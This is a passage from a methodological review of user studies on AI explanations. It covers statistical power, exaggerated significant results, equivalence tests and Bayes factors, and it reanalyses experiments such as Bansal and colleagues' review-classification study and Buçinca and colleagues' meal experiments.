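The first row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores in the two conditions. No row accounts for variation between items, which would make every figure larger.

An effect of 1.1 is very large. It would mean that the average person with explanations did better than about 86% of people without them. A study with 30 participants can detect an effect that large but is unlikely to detect much smaller ones. Even the design in the last row would have only a 22% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, which is Haag's pooled estimate for adding explanations to advice.

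Some recent experiments are several times larger than Rong and colleagues' usual starting point. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and Bogani and colleagues' email study are two examples, but both divided their participants among several conditions.

Cyber security, a neighbouring field, has had a fuller audit of its statistical power. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies?*, extracted 431 effect sizes from user studies published between 2006 and 2016. He calculated each test's power for conventional small, medium and large effects rather than the observed effects, which might be inflated. About half of the tests had 80% power to detect a medium effect (0.5), but almost no study had that power for a small effect (0.2).

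Medium effects may also be rarer than those researchers assumed. Small studies in the sample reported larger effects than big ones, which would happen if small studies without significant results stayed unpublished. Groß extrapolated the trend to a study with 100% power and estimated an average effect of 0.26, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.40. A study with 64 people per group, planned for an effect of 0.5, would have only about 31% power to detect an effect that small. The estimate is rough because it mixes very different research questions and because researchers who expect a strong effect may sensibly recruit fewer people, though Groß thought this unlikely in a field with few well-established effects.

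He also checked whether results would stay significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Of the 431 tests, 54% were significant without the correction and 38% with it. The correction he used is the most conservative of the common ones, so 38% is a pessimistic figure. Other work on security suggests that low power is a bigger problem when participants are scarce. Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith (2023), in *SoK*, examined 54 papers that studied software developers and found that many lacked the power to detect even large effects.

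### Missing comparisons and missing tests

A large sample does not help if a study has nothing to compare its result with. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies. They conclude that most fall short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that the studies poorly reflect real users and applications.

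A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case. An example is "the system recommends refusal because its analysis supports refusal". If people trust the AI as much with a placebo as with a genuine explanation, the content of the genuine explanation did not produce the trust. Comparing genuine explanations with advice alone cannot show this, because the advice-only condition removes both the content and the reassuring presence of an explanation. A placebo is most useful in studies of trust and satisfaction, which may rise simply because the system offers a reason. It is less useful to a bank that only wants to know whether a new screen improves decisions.

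In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated AI explanations. Most had ten or fewer participants. In 24 papers, the clinicians only gave opinions, such as on the quality of an explanation, and made no decisions about patients. Sixteen papers assessed an explanation method without comparing it to an alternative, and the review's breakdown of results by study aim lists only two that compared AI with explanations to the same kind of AI without them. None of the 42 had preregistered its plan by publishing it before collecting data.

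In 29 of the papers, the researchers ran no significance test. Across all the papers, 21 reported a positive effect, 14 a mixed one and only one no benefit. Fifteen of the 21 positive results came without a test. Babakov and colleagues add that papers without tests reported positive effects more often than papers with them (54% against 46%), but with 28 papers in one group and 13 in the other, that gap could easily be chance. Adding tests would have shown how uncertain the results were, but most of these studies would still have been inconclusive, because a test on data from ten clinicians can rarely detect anything but a very large effect.

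### Careless answers

Studies with larger samples usually recruit online. Of the 206 studies that Peters and Carman reviewed for cultural bias, 29% recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 9% through Prolific. Peters and Carman describe Prolific's participants as more attentive and more honest, citing comparisons of the two platforms.

Inattention usually shrinks an effect. Suppose a share c of each group ignores the material and guesses. The guessers add no difference between the groups, so the observed difference is (1 − c) times the true one. In the invented loan experiment, advice raised accuracy by 8 points. If a fifth of participants guessed, the gain would fall to 6.4 points. Because guessers average 50%, the scores would also spread out, and the effect size would drop from 0.50 to about 0.38. Each group would then need about 110 people instead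 of 63.

Some careless participants instead accept every recommendation without reading it. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they score 80%, whereas they would score 50% by guessing in the unaided group. If a tenth of participants did this, the apparent gain from advice would grow from 8 points to 10.2. The difference between advice with and without explanations would shrink, because these participants score the same in both conditions. They would also raise measured over-reliance, even though they accept wrong advice out of lack of interest in the task rather than poor judgement about the AI.

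### Participants who ask a chatbot

A participant assigned to work unaided may still get AI help, for example by pasting each loan application into a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates of how many online participants use AI range from 0% to 35%. Those estimates depend on participants' own reports or on error-prone detection software. Most come from single studies, and some come from tasks that invite AI use, such as summarising scientific text.

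Sehgal and colleagues observed the behaviour more directly. They linked the donated chat histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to the workers' records on the platform. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to judge whether chats that overlapped with a submission had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. It identified such help in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), with no detectable rise over the period.

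Still, 68% of the 408 workers had used AI at least once, though 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI on a study. A second group reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which hides their answer to any single statement. The estimate from those counts was 14%. The two figures did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that people were hiding their AI use when asked directly.

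At a rate of 1%, chatbot use would barely affect most results. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which assistance on 10% of submissions reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the (1 − c) rule predicts. At 1%, the effect would fall only to 0.396, a change far smaller than chance variation in a study with a few dozen people per group. In a different simulation, AI use affected 4.4% of responses and inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points, so the direction of the error depends on the task.

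The 1% average may also understate how often participants use AI help in experiments on explanations and oversight. Assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and about half of the assisted submissions involved help with knowledge or reasoning questions. An experiment that pays a bonus for each correct judgement has several of these features. The 1% also excludes other chatbots, although three-quarters of the workers who donated their histories used another AI service more than once a month. However, the figure could be too high for workers in general, because weekly ChatGPT users probably seek AI help more than the average worker does.

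Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision, including all 60 for which the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI.

These results come from Prolific and may not hold for Mechanical Turk, which supplied participants for three times as many of the studies in Peters and Carman's 2024 review as Prolific did. But those studies appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so inattentive participants are a more likely problem in them than AI-written answers.

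### When a small study is enough

Small studies can be reasonable when the aim is to find problems rather than measure an average effect. If 30% of users would misread a chart in an explanation, a study of six people has an 88% chance of including at least one who misreads it, and the designer can then fix the chart. Six people are too few to establish how common the mistake is. Even if ten people use the chart and none misreads it, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

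Interviews have a similar justification. Ten loan officers explaining why they ignore an AI's explanations may give reasons that no questionnaire would have listed. Researchers still need to justify their sample size, but none of the 27 purely qualitative studies in Peters and Carman's 2023 review did so.

A small sample is also reasonable for testing an early prototype, since recruiting 400 people would be wasteful when the design may change next week. Peters and Carman accept this, but only 11 of the 220 studies they reviewed were presented as preliminary or exploratory. That figure is probably somewhat low for the field, because they excluded papers that offered only a preliminary analysis and studies with five people or fewer. Still, testing a prototype does not justify a small sample if the paper then makes claims about what users in general prefer.

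Small samples are hardest to avoid when the participants are scarce experts. Radiologists, for example, are expensive and busy, and a study of five may be the only one that researchers can afford. Researchers can recover some power by having each expert judge many cases both with and without explanations. If this raised the correlation between an expert's scores in the two conditions from 0.5 to 0.8, ten experts could detect an effect of about 0.63 instead of 1.0. In the clinical review, though, the most common number of cases per participant was also ten or fewer. A study that is small because experts are scarce still gives an imprecise estimate. Babakov and colleagues give a breakdown for 25 papers with no more than ten clinicians, of which 13 reported a positive effect.

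## What does a significant or a null result from a small study show?

Suppose a researcher gives 50 people AI advice and another 50 the same advice with explanations, and the explanations truly raise accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. That is Haag's pooled estimate, and it equals 1.4 percentage points in the invented loan experiment. The estimated effect has a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2, so it is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 from zero. The study's power is therefore about 7%.

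If 1,000 researchers each ran this study, about 66 would find a significant benefit, 8 a significant harm and 926 a null result. Every significant estimate of benefit would be more than four times the true effect, because smaller estimates would not reach significance. About one in nine significant results would show harm when the true effect is a benefit.

### Exaggeration and sign errors

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these two problems type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors, terms from a 2000 paper by Gelman and Tuerlinckx. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their signs, divided by the true effect. In the example the significant estimates average 0.48, so the ratio is 5.3. The sign-error rate is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign. For a positive true effect D and a standard error s,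 where Z follows the standard bell curve:

power = P(Z > 1.96 − D/s) + P(Z < −1.96 − D/s)

The first term is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the chance of one in the wrong direction. With D/s = 0.45 they are 6.55% and 0.80%, so the sign-error rate is 0.80/7.35, or 11%. Larger groups reduce both errors. These are the figures for a true effect of 0.09:

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant effect | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
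|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.39 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.28 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 250 | 17% | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,940 | 80% | 0.06 | 1.1 | almost never |

The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. All 1,000 estimates would average 0.09, but readers are misled if they see only the significant ones because the others were unpublished or left out of the abstract.

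Even with a large sample, a significant result can be misleading if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin reexamined a survey of 2,972 people in which the first child was a girl for 56% of the most attractive parents and 48% of the others (p = .015). Known influences on the sex ratio at birth rarely change the percentage of girls by more than a point or two. Even if attractiveness changed it by one percentage point, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the effect about eightfold on average.

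The calculation needs an assumed true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study, because a significant estimate is likely to be inflated. An outside figure can also be wrong. Haag's 0.09 is an average over many kinds of explanation, and a particular one may work much better. If its true effect were 0.3, the study would have 32% power, significant estimates would be 1.7 times too large on average, and sign errors would be very rare. The worked case therefore gives a reason to distrust the size of a surprising result, but it can't establish that any particular result is false.

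Lakens and several colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) that the two measures should be dropped because they help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results. They say a researcher who finds an effect of exactly zero implausible should test against a minimum effect instead of counting sign errors. To warn about inflated estimates, they prefer to report the smallest effect that could have been significant, or an estimate corrected for selection. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Lakens interpreted Gelman as having backed away from recommending the measures for regular use. Gelman replied on the same page that he still recommends them, but seldom uses them himself because he seldom selects results by significance, the practice they were designed to expose.

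Someone reading a small study of explanations will reach much the same conclusion with either approach. The smallest significant effect, 0.39 in the worked case, can be calculated without guessing the true effect. But a reader needs some idea of how large such effects usually are to judge that 0.39 is implausibly large.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the 50-per-group study finds a difference of exactly zero. The 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.39 standard deviations, or about 6.3 percentage points either way in the loan experiment. The study therefore can't rule out a benefit or a harm large enough to matter.

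The null result alone is even weaker evidence. It had a 93% chance of occurring if explanations add 0.09 and a 95% chance if they add nothing, so it hardly favours one possibility over the other.

To show that an effect is too small to matter, a researcher needs a different test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual one. The researcher sets limits on either side of zero at the smallest effect of interest, say 3 percentage points, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether a harm of 3 points or more can be rejected, and the other tests the same for a benefit. If both can be rejected at the 5% level, the effect is statistically equivalent to zero within those limits. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside them. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

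An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test together have four possible outcomes. With limits of ±3 points and invented results, they look like this:

| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No clear effect, and none large enough to matter |
| 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 2.5 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| 5.0 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.0 to 8.0 | A real effect, possibly large enough to matter |
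| 0.0 | −5.3 to 5.3 | −6.3 to 6.3 | Inconclusive |

The last row is the worked example. The results in the first and last rows are both "not significant" on an ordinary test, but the bank can answer its question only from the first.

### What it costs to show that an effect is negligible

If the true effect is exactly zero, a study needs about 17.1/Δ² people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within ±Δ. This is slightly more than the 15.7/d² needed to detect an effect of that size. Lakens gives 429 people per group for limits of ±0.2 and 1,713 for ±0.1. For limits of ±0.09, the formula gives about 2,100.

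With 50 people per group, the 90% interval extends 0.33 on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside ±0.2 whatever the data. Showing equivalence within those limits requires at least about 136 people per group, and even then the estimate would have to be almost exactly zero.

These numbers also hold only if explanations have no effect. If explanations add 0.09, as Haag estimates, a study's estimate will usually be closer to the upper limit, and the study will need just over 1,000 people per group to show that the effect is below 0.2. A study planned for an effect of zero would therefore be too small if Haag's estimate is right.

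The conclusion depends on where the researcher sets the limits. Lakens prefers to base them on theory or on costs and benefits, as the bank would. If neither gives a figure, he suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to study, which with 100 people per group means limits of about ±0.41. Those limits reflect what the study can rule out, but a smaller effect may still be worthwhile, and a bank might well pay for an effect of 0.3.

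For replications, Lakens describes setting the limit at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the original had 50 people per group, the limit is about 0.30, and the replication needs about 125 per group. Passing this test shows that the original study was too small to detect the effect reliably, but not whether a smaller effect exists and matters.

Because the conclusion depends so heavily on the limits, researchers should set them before seeing the data and report them with the result. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) compares two reports of the same null result. The poor version gives a p-value of .92 and concludes that there was no effect. The better one also gives the limits of ±0.20, the estimate of 0.02 and its 90% interval.

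### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A researcher can use it to measure how strongly a null result favours "no effect" over a stated alternative, but the alternative is hard to specify and the answer depends on it. In the worked case with an observed difference of zero, the data favour no effect by 2.7 to 1 over a hypothesis that effects are typically around 0.5 in either direction, but by only 1.1 to 1 over a hypothesis that they are typically around 0.1.

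Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, analysed one invented trial of meditation for back pain in different ways. The trial had 332 patients per group, and the difference between groups was not significant (p = .101). The smallest change that patients notice is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, and an equivalence test rejected any effect that large or larger. The Bayes factor favoured no effect by only 2.95 to 1 over an alternative based on earlier trials of psychological treatments. These results don't conflict, because the equivalence test was about whether patients would notice the effect, while the Bayes factor was about whether meditation worked about as well as those other treatments.

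### The best-known null result

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported the most-cited null result on explanations. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that in almost all earlier experiments where explanations improved accuracy, the AI alone did better than people working with it, so participants could improve simply by agreeing with it more. The researchers therefore chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other.

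The study recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk for three tasks. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another did the same for 50 book reviews. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 in each set. A third group answered 20 reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), of which the AI got 13 right. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked unaided, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

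One version of the explanations supported only the AI's answer, another also supported its second choice, and an "adaptive" version added the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. In some conditions a researcher wrote or selected the explanation, to test whether better explanations would help. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right, and earned money for each correct answer. In the review tasks they earned a further bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

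On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people shown the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. In all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer changed their beer-review score from 89% to 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = .24). The differences for books (p = .22) and the LSAT (p = .64) were not significant either, and neither the adaptive nor the researcher-made explanations did significantly better.

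Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall null. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered accuracy on beer reviews and the LSAT but raised it by 5% on book reviews. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT. If the effect of explanations varied between the items the AI got wrong with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as assumed earlier, a study with eight of them could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 15 points.

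The researchers also coded how participants described using the AI. Only 5% described using the explanations to check its reasoning, while 9% described using them to read faster. This is one plausible reason the explanations did so little to help people catch mistakes.

### What the tests make of it

With 100 people per group, each comparison had 80% power only for an effect of about 0.40, and about 10% power for an effect of 0.09. The published test statistics give the following approximate effects for adding an explanation of the AI's answer to its answer and confidence score:

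| Task | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.11 |
| Book reviews | 0.17 | −0.10 to 0.45 |
| LSAT questions | 0.06 | −0.22 to 0.34 |
| Simple average | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 |

No single task could have passed an equivalence test at ±0.2, because every group had fewer than 136 people. The average effect across tasks does pass, with a 90% interval of −0.11 to 0.16, though the ±0.2 limits were not set in advance. The Bayes factor for the average favours no effect over typical effects of 0.5 by about 6 to 1, but over typical effects of 0.1 by only 1.5 to 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a medium-sized benefit on tasks like these. It is also compatible with Haag's 0.09, so it does not prove that explanations add nothing.

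The result looks more decisive in percentage points. Participants' scores on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about 0.5. A company that would buy explanations only if they added 2 points would have reason not to buy them, at least for those 50 reviews. In the loan experiment, where the standard deviation was 16 points, the same standardised interval would have been nearly three times as wide in percentage points. Lakens recommends setting limits in raw units when such differences matter.

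That precision applies only to the reviews used. If the effect varied from review to review by 15 points, the interval for beer reviews in general would run from a loss of about 5.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The comparison group saw a confidence score, which already flagged doubtful answers, so a benefit from explanations was harder to show than in a study whose comparison group sees only the AI's answer.

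### When the explanation has nothing to add

A null result can be precise and still reveal little about a type of explanation, if the task left it no room to help. Someone who already classifies almost every review correctly can't benefit much from highlighted words. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring the room before interpreting the result. They define three quantities:

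- The theoretical value is how much better an ideal reasoner would decide by using all the information in the case than by knowing only how common each outcome is. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation.
- The human-complementary value is how much of that information people's decisions without the explanation fail to capture.
- The behavioural value is the change in real people's performance when they receive the explanation, as measured in a randomised experiment.

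Suppose that half the loans in the invented experiment were repaid, and that an ideal reasoner could judge 85% of them correctly from the applications. Someone who knew only that half were repaid would score 50%, so the theoretical value is 35 points. People with advice alone scored 73%, which leaves a human-complementary value of about 12 points. Adding explanations left accuracy at 73%, so their behavioural value was zero. That would be a disappointing result with 12 points available, but if people had already scored 84% with advice alone, a zero would have been nearly inevitable because only 1 point was left to gain.

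The ideal reasoner in these definitions knows how features relate to outcomes and always picks the best action. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's prediction cannot improve such a reasoner's decisions. All applicants with the same features and the same prediction receive the same explanation, so it cannot separate those who will default from those who will not. The reasoner's estimate of the probability of default stays the same, and so does the best decision. By the same argument, the AI's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who can see everything the AI saw.

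Explanations of this kind can therefore help only because people fall short of the ideal. An explanation may highlight a feature that a person overlooked, or it may give a bad reason, which lets the person recognise that the prediction is probably wrong. The proof does not cover explanations that add new facts, such as a document about the applicant that neither the person nor the AI had seen.

Guo and colleagues then applied the method to data from two earlier experiments and to a simulated audit of a language model. In one of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without explanations, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information. All three kinds of explanation improved accuracy: highlighted words by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), similar examples by 8 (4 to 11), and randomly highlighted words by 7 (3 to 10).

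Random highlights are a placebo, yet they achieved most of the improvement, so the experiment gives little sign that the content of the explanations filled a gap in people's knowledge. The highlights probably helped because any explanation made people follow the AI more. In the two experiments on deceptive reviews that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, unaided people were right 51% and 55% of the time and the AI about 87% and 86%, so following the AI more often would have raised people's accuracy whatever prompted them to do it.

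The other reanalysis used Bansal and colleagues' data from the beer and book reviews, including the original explanations and decisions. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions had not already captured, except on book reviews when they supported only the AI's answer. The behavioural values ranged from −2 to 1 percentage points. For beer reviews, explaining both possible answers did slight harm, with an interval of −3 to −1. Guo and colleagues conclude that the framework would have predicted the null result before anyone ran the study.

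Guo and colleagues made that prediction after the result was known, and it depends on an approximation. Almost every review is unique, so an ideal reasoner given the full text could memorise the right answers. They therefore sorted the reviews and explanations into clusters, and told the reasoner only which cluster each belonged to. They point out that the calculated limit is then guaranteed to apply only to people who see the same simplified material. Bansal and colleagues' participants read the full reviews, and might have used details that the clusters left out. The contrast between the two tasks is still persuasive, because people were close to chance at detecting deception and already right about most beer reviews, but exactly how much explanations could have helped is less certain.

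### Is a wrong answer a bad decision?

Many studies go beyond comparing accuracy and conclude that participants relied on the AI too much or were biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that such a conclusion requires a well-defined decision problem. Participants must know the possible outcomes, their options and how the researcher will score each choice. They also need enough information about how the evidence relates to the outcomes. A perfectly rational person, given only what the participants received, should be able to work out the best choice.

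If an AI is right 84% of the time and nothing on the screen helps participants tell which answers are wrong, accepting every answer is the best policy. A researcher who marks those decisions against the answer key will still record over-reliance on every item the AI gets wrong, even though the participants made the best choice they could with the information they had.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt with perceptions or subjective reactions. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten (26%) gave participants enough information to support such a conclusion, seven in every condition and three in only some. Another four papers were too vague to classify. Only seven of the 39 scored answers in the analysis by the same rule used to reward participants. The two coders divided the studies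 between them and discussed the difficult ones, so another team might classify a few differently, but probably not enough to reverse the finding.

Hullman and colleagues defend precise tasks against the objection that vague ones might be more realistic, because real decisions are rarely well specified. Nobody tells a loan officer the exact cost of a wrongful refusal, and officers bring knowledge that no experimenter supplied. Hullman and colleagues reply that people outside the laboratory have their own goals and beliefs, even when nobody has written them down. A participant in a vague experiment does not automatically take on a loan officer's goals and has to guess what the researcher wants. Different people guess differently, and the researcher can't tell those differences from differences in skill. Where prior knowledge matters, researchers can record each participant's own judgement before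 showing the AI's answer and count it as part of the available information.

The reply is convincing about claims of bias, but it does not show that a precisely specified experiment predicts what loan officers do. Hullman and colleagues call that step a leap of faith. They also accept that a randomised experiment can establish that one display produces more accurate decisions than another, even when the problem is poorly defined. Bansal and colleagues' accuracy comparison therefore holds even if their participants could not have worked out the best choice on every item, but their description of the participants' trust as "blind" needs more support. A bank has reason to care about both accuracy and whether trust is blind, because a loan officer who makes a mistake by sensibly following the AI's advice needs better information, and further training in scepticism might only lead them to reject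 good advice.

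## Do proxy tasks predict how people decide?

Hullman and colleagues describe a leap of faith from a tidy experiment to a real decision. That leap is larger when participants make no decision in the experiment. In forward simulation, they only predict the AI's answer. In counterfactual simulation, they learn the AI's answer to one case and predict its answer to an altered version.

Both tasks are convenient because researchers can score answers against the AI's own output. In a study of loan advice, they don't have to wait to find out which borrowers defaulted. Prediction also gives a cleaner measure of what people learned from an explanation, because in a decision task they can do well using their own knowledge of loans. But the results may not carry over to real decisions, since people who have to predict the AI's output must pay attention to its explanation, whereas a loan officer can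 skip it.

Researchers still rely on a link between proxy tasks and how people decide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats a positive correlation between simulation accuracy and people's judgements of usefulness as established, and uses an AI model instead of people to make the predictions. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), however, AI models used this way can make predictions without relying on the explanations. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation "decision tasks", so readers can't tell from the label alone which kind of task a study used.

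### The meal experiments

The best-known test of whether proxy tasks predict decisions is a pair of meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify 24 meals by fat content. For half the meals, the explanation was four pictures of similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of ingredients the AI had recognised, which people could combine with general rules about which foods are fatty. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 meals.

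In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen worked unaided, 19 saw only advice, and 65 saw advice with explanations. As before, half of the explanations were examples and half were ingredient lists.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Predicted the AI correctly, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted the AI correctly, faulty explanations | 40% | 41% |
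| Share of people who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Share of people who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Judged the meal correctly, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the meal correctly, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of people who trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Share of people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

The reversal in preference is the clearest difference between the two tasks' results. If the underlying preference were the same, chance would rarely produce 62% in one sample and 37% in the other. However, the task was not the only difference between the experiments. Participants were recruited separately and paid $2 in one experiment and $5 in the other, and the explanations in the decision task also stated the AI's recommendation.

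The proxy and decision tasks lead to the same conclusion when overall accuracy is the only measure. Neither experiment found a significant difference between examples and ingredient lists. With an AI that is right three times out of four, the differences in the decision task nearly cancel, so overall accuracy is about 74% with examples and 73% with lists.

The tasks' results differed on the meals that the AI got wrong, where the proxy task showed no difference and the decision task showed a 15-point difference. But to succeed on those meals, people had to reproduce the AI's mistake in the proxy task and reject it in the decision task. Someone who sees "avocado" listed for a plate of apples might do either, depending on the question.

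Buçinca and colleagues attribute their results to mental effort. People in the proxy task rated ingredient lists as more demanding than examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale) and preferred the examples. People in the decision task could avoid the effort by accepting the AI's answer, and may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of competence. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the decision experiment did not measure mental demand.

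A third study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which is closer to the proxy-task results than to the online decision-task results. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If these people had shared the online participants' preferences, there would have been only about a 2% chance of eight or more choosing the examples, so the difference is probably real. The cause is less certain because graduate students in a laboratory differ from online workers in many ways besides talking. The think-aloud participants also agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples, the reverse of the online result. Researchers who use thinking aloud to study decisions have reason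 to suspect that it changes how people decide.

### Auditing the meal experiments

The decision experiment also compared explanations with advice alone. People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, and those who saw only advice were right 68% of the time. The paper reports F(1, 2014) = 5.10, p = .02. The 84 people in the two groups gave 24 answers each, or 2,016 in all, and the 2,014 degrees of freedom show that the test treated these answers as independent.

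Accounting for clustering divides F by the design effect, which is 1 + 23 × ICC when each person gives 24 answers. With 84 people, F has to exceed about 3.96 to be significant at the 5% level. The F of 5.10 falls below that once the design effect passes 5.10/3.96 = 1.29, which happens at an ICC of about 0.013. At an ICC of 0.1, F would be about 1.5 and p about .22, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 3 points of harm to 15 points of benefit.

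The true ICC could be below 0.013, as it was among the people judging used cars in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. But a result that holds only if participants hardly differ from one another is weak evidence that explanations improved on advice.

The comparison with unaided people is much more robust, although only 18 people worked unaided. They judged 46% of the meals correctly, while people who had advice judged 72% correctly (F = 118.07). Even if each person's 24 answers carried no more information than one answer, F would be 4.9, which is still significant.

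The test behind the finding on wrong advice, F(1, 64) = 7.02, was properly based on the 65 people rather than their individual answers. The 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 4 to 26 points. The finding's weakness is that each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. On average, people caught 1.9 of the three with examples and 1.4 with ingredient lists. If the gap varied between meals by 15 points, the interval for meals in general would just include zero if the wrong recommendations always came from the same six meals, but would exclude zero if they were spread over all 24.

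Buçinca and colleagues report that they replicated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and found the same pattern of significance in the main results. This makes the finding on wrong advice more credible, at least for these meals. The replication does less to support the comparison with advice alone, because repeating the analysis would repeat the error. If explanations had no effect, such a test would still be significant about 28% of the time at an ICC of 0.1.

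The scoring in the proxy experiment gave participants little reason to use the explanations, even though the instructions directed their attention to them. Participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right on 18 of the 24 meals, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%. The actual participants scored 64%.

### Earlier experiments with more explanations

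In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) chose items for their simulation tests so that the model was right on half and wrong on half, and people who guessed the true answer would score only 50%. They also kept the cases that people studied with explanations separate from the cases on which they had to predict the model's answer, because many explanations give that answer away.

Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests on film reviews or on records used to predict income. In the forward version, they studied 16 cases with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new cases. Then they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and predicted again. The study tested five explanation methods, including LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a prediction, and a prototype method, which shows a similar known case.

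LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income records, and the prototype method raised it by 10 points in counterfactual simulation. No other gain was significant, and the 95% intervals typically extended 9 or 10 points on either side of the estimate. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce one significant result on average. No group studied the cases a second time without explanations, so extra practice could account for part of any gain in the forward test.

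Not every recent study uses the balanced design. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified texts themselves and then predicted a model's output with the help of an explanation. The researchers chose texts on which each method was 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant who could classify the texts and assumed the model was right would have done well without reading any explanation.

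None of these simulation studies also had people make decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had the same people predict a model's output and make their own decisions. In its first experiment, about 1,000 participants saw a model that priced New York apartments. The model used either two features or eight, and its calculation was either visible or hidden. On typical apartments, all four versions gave the same rounded prediction. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

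People who saw the two-feature calculation were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its calculation hidden. Following it more would have made them more accurate. A second experiment with lower prices and a third with a different measure of advice-taking had the same result. The first experiment was planned to detect a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

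Simulation would still have identified the worst of these four versions for decisions, though not a best one. The eight-feature model with a visible calculation was the hardest to predict, and people who used it also made the worst price estimates in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it afterward.

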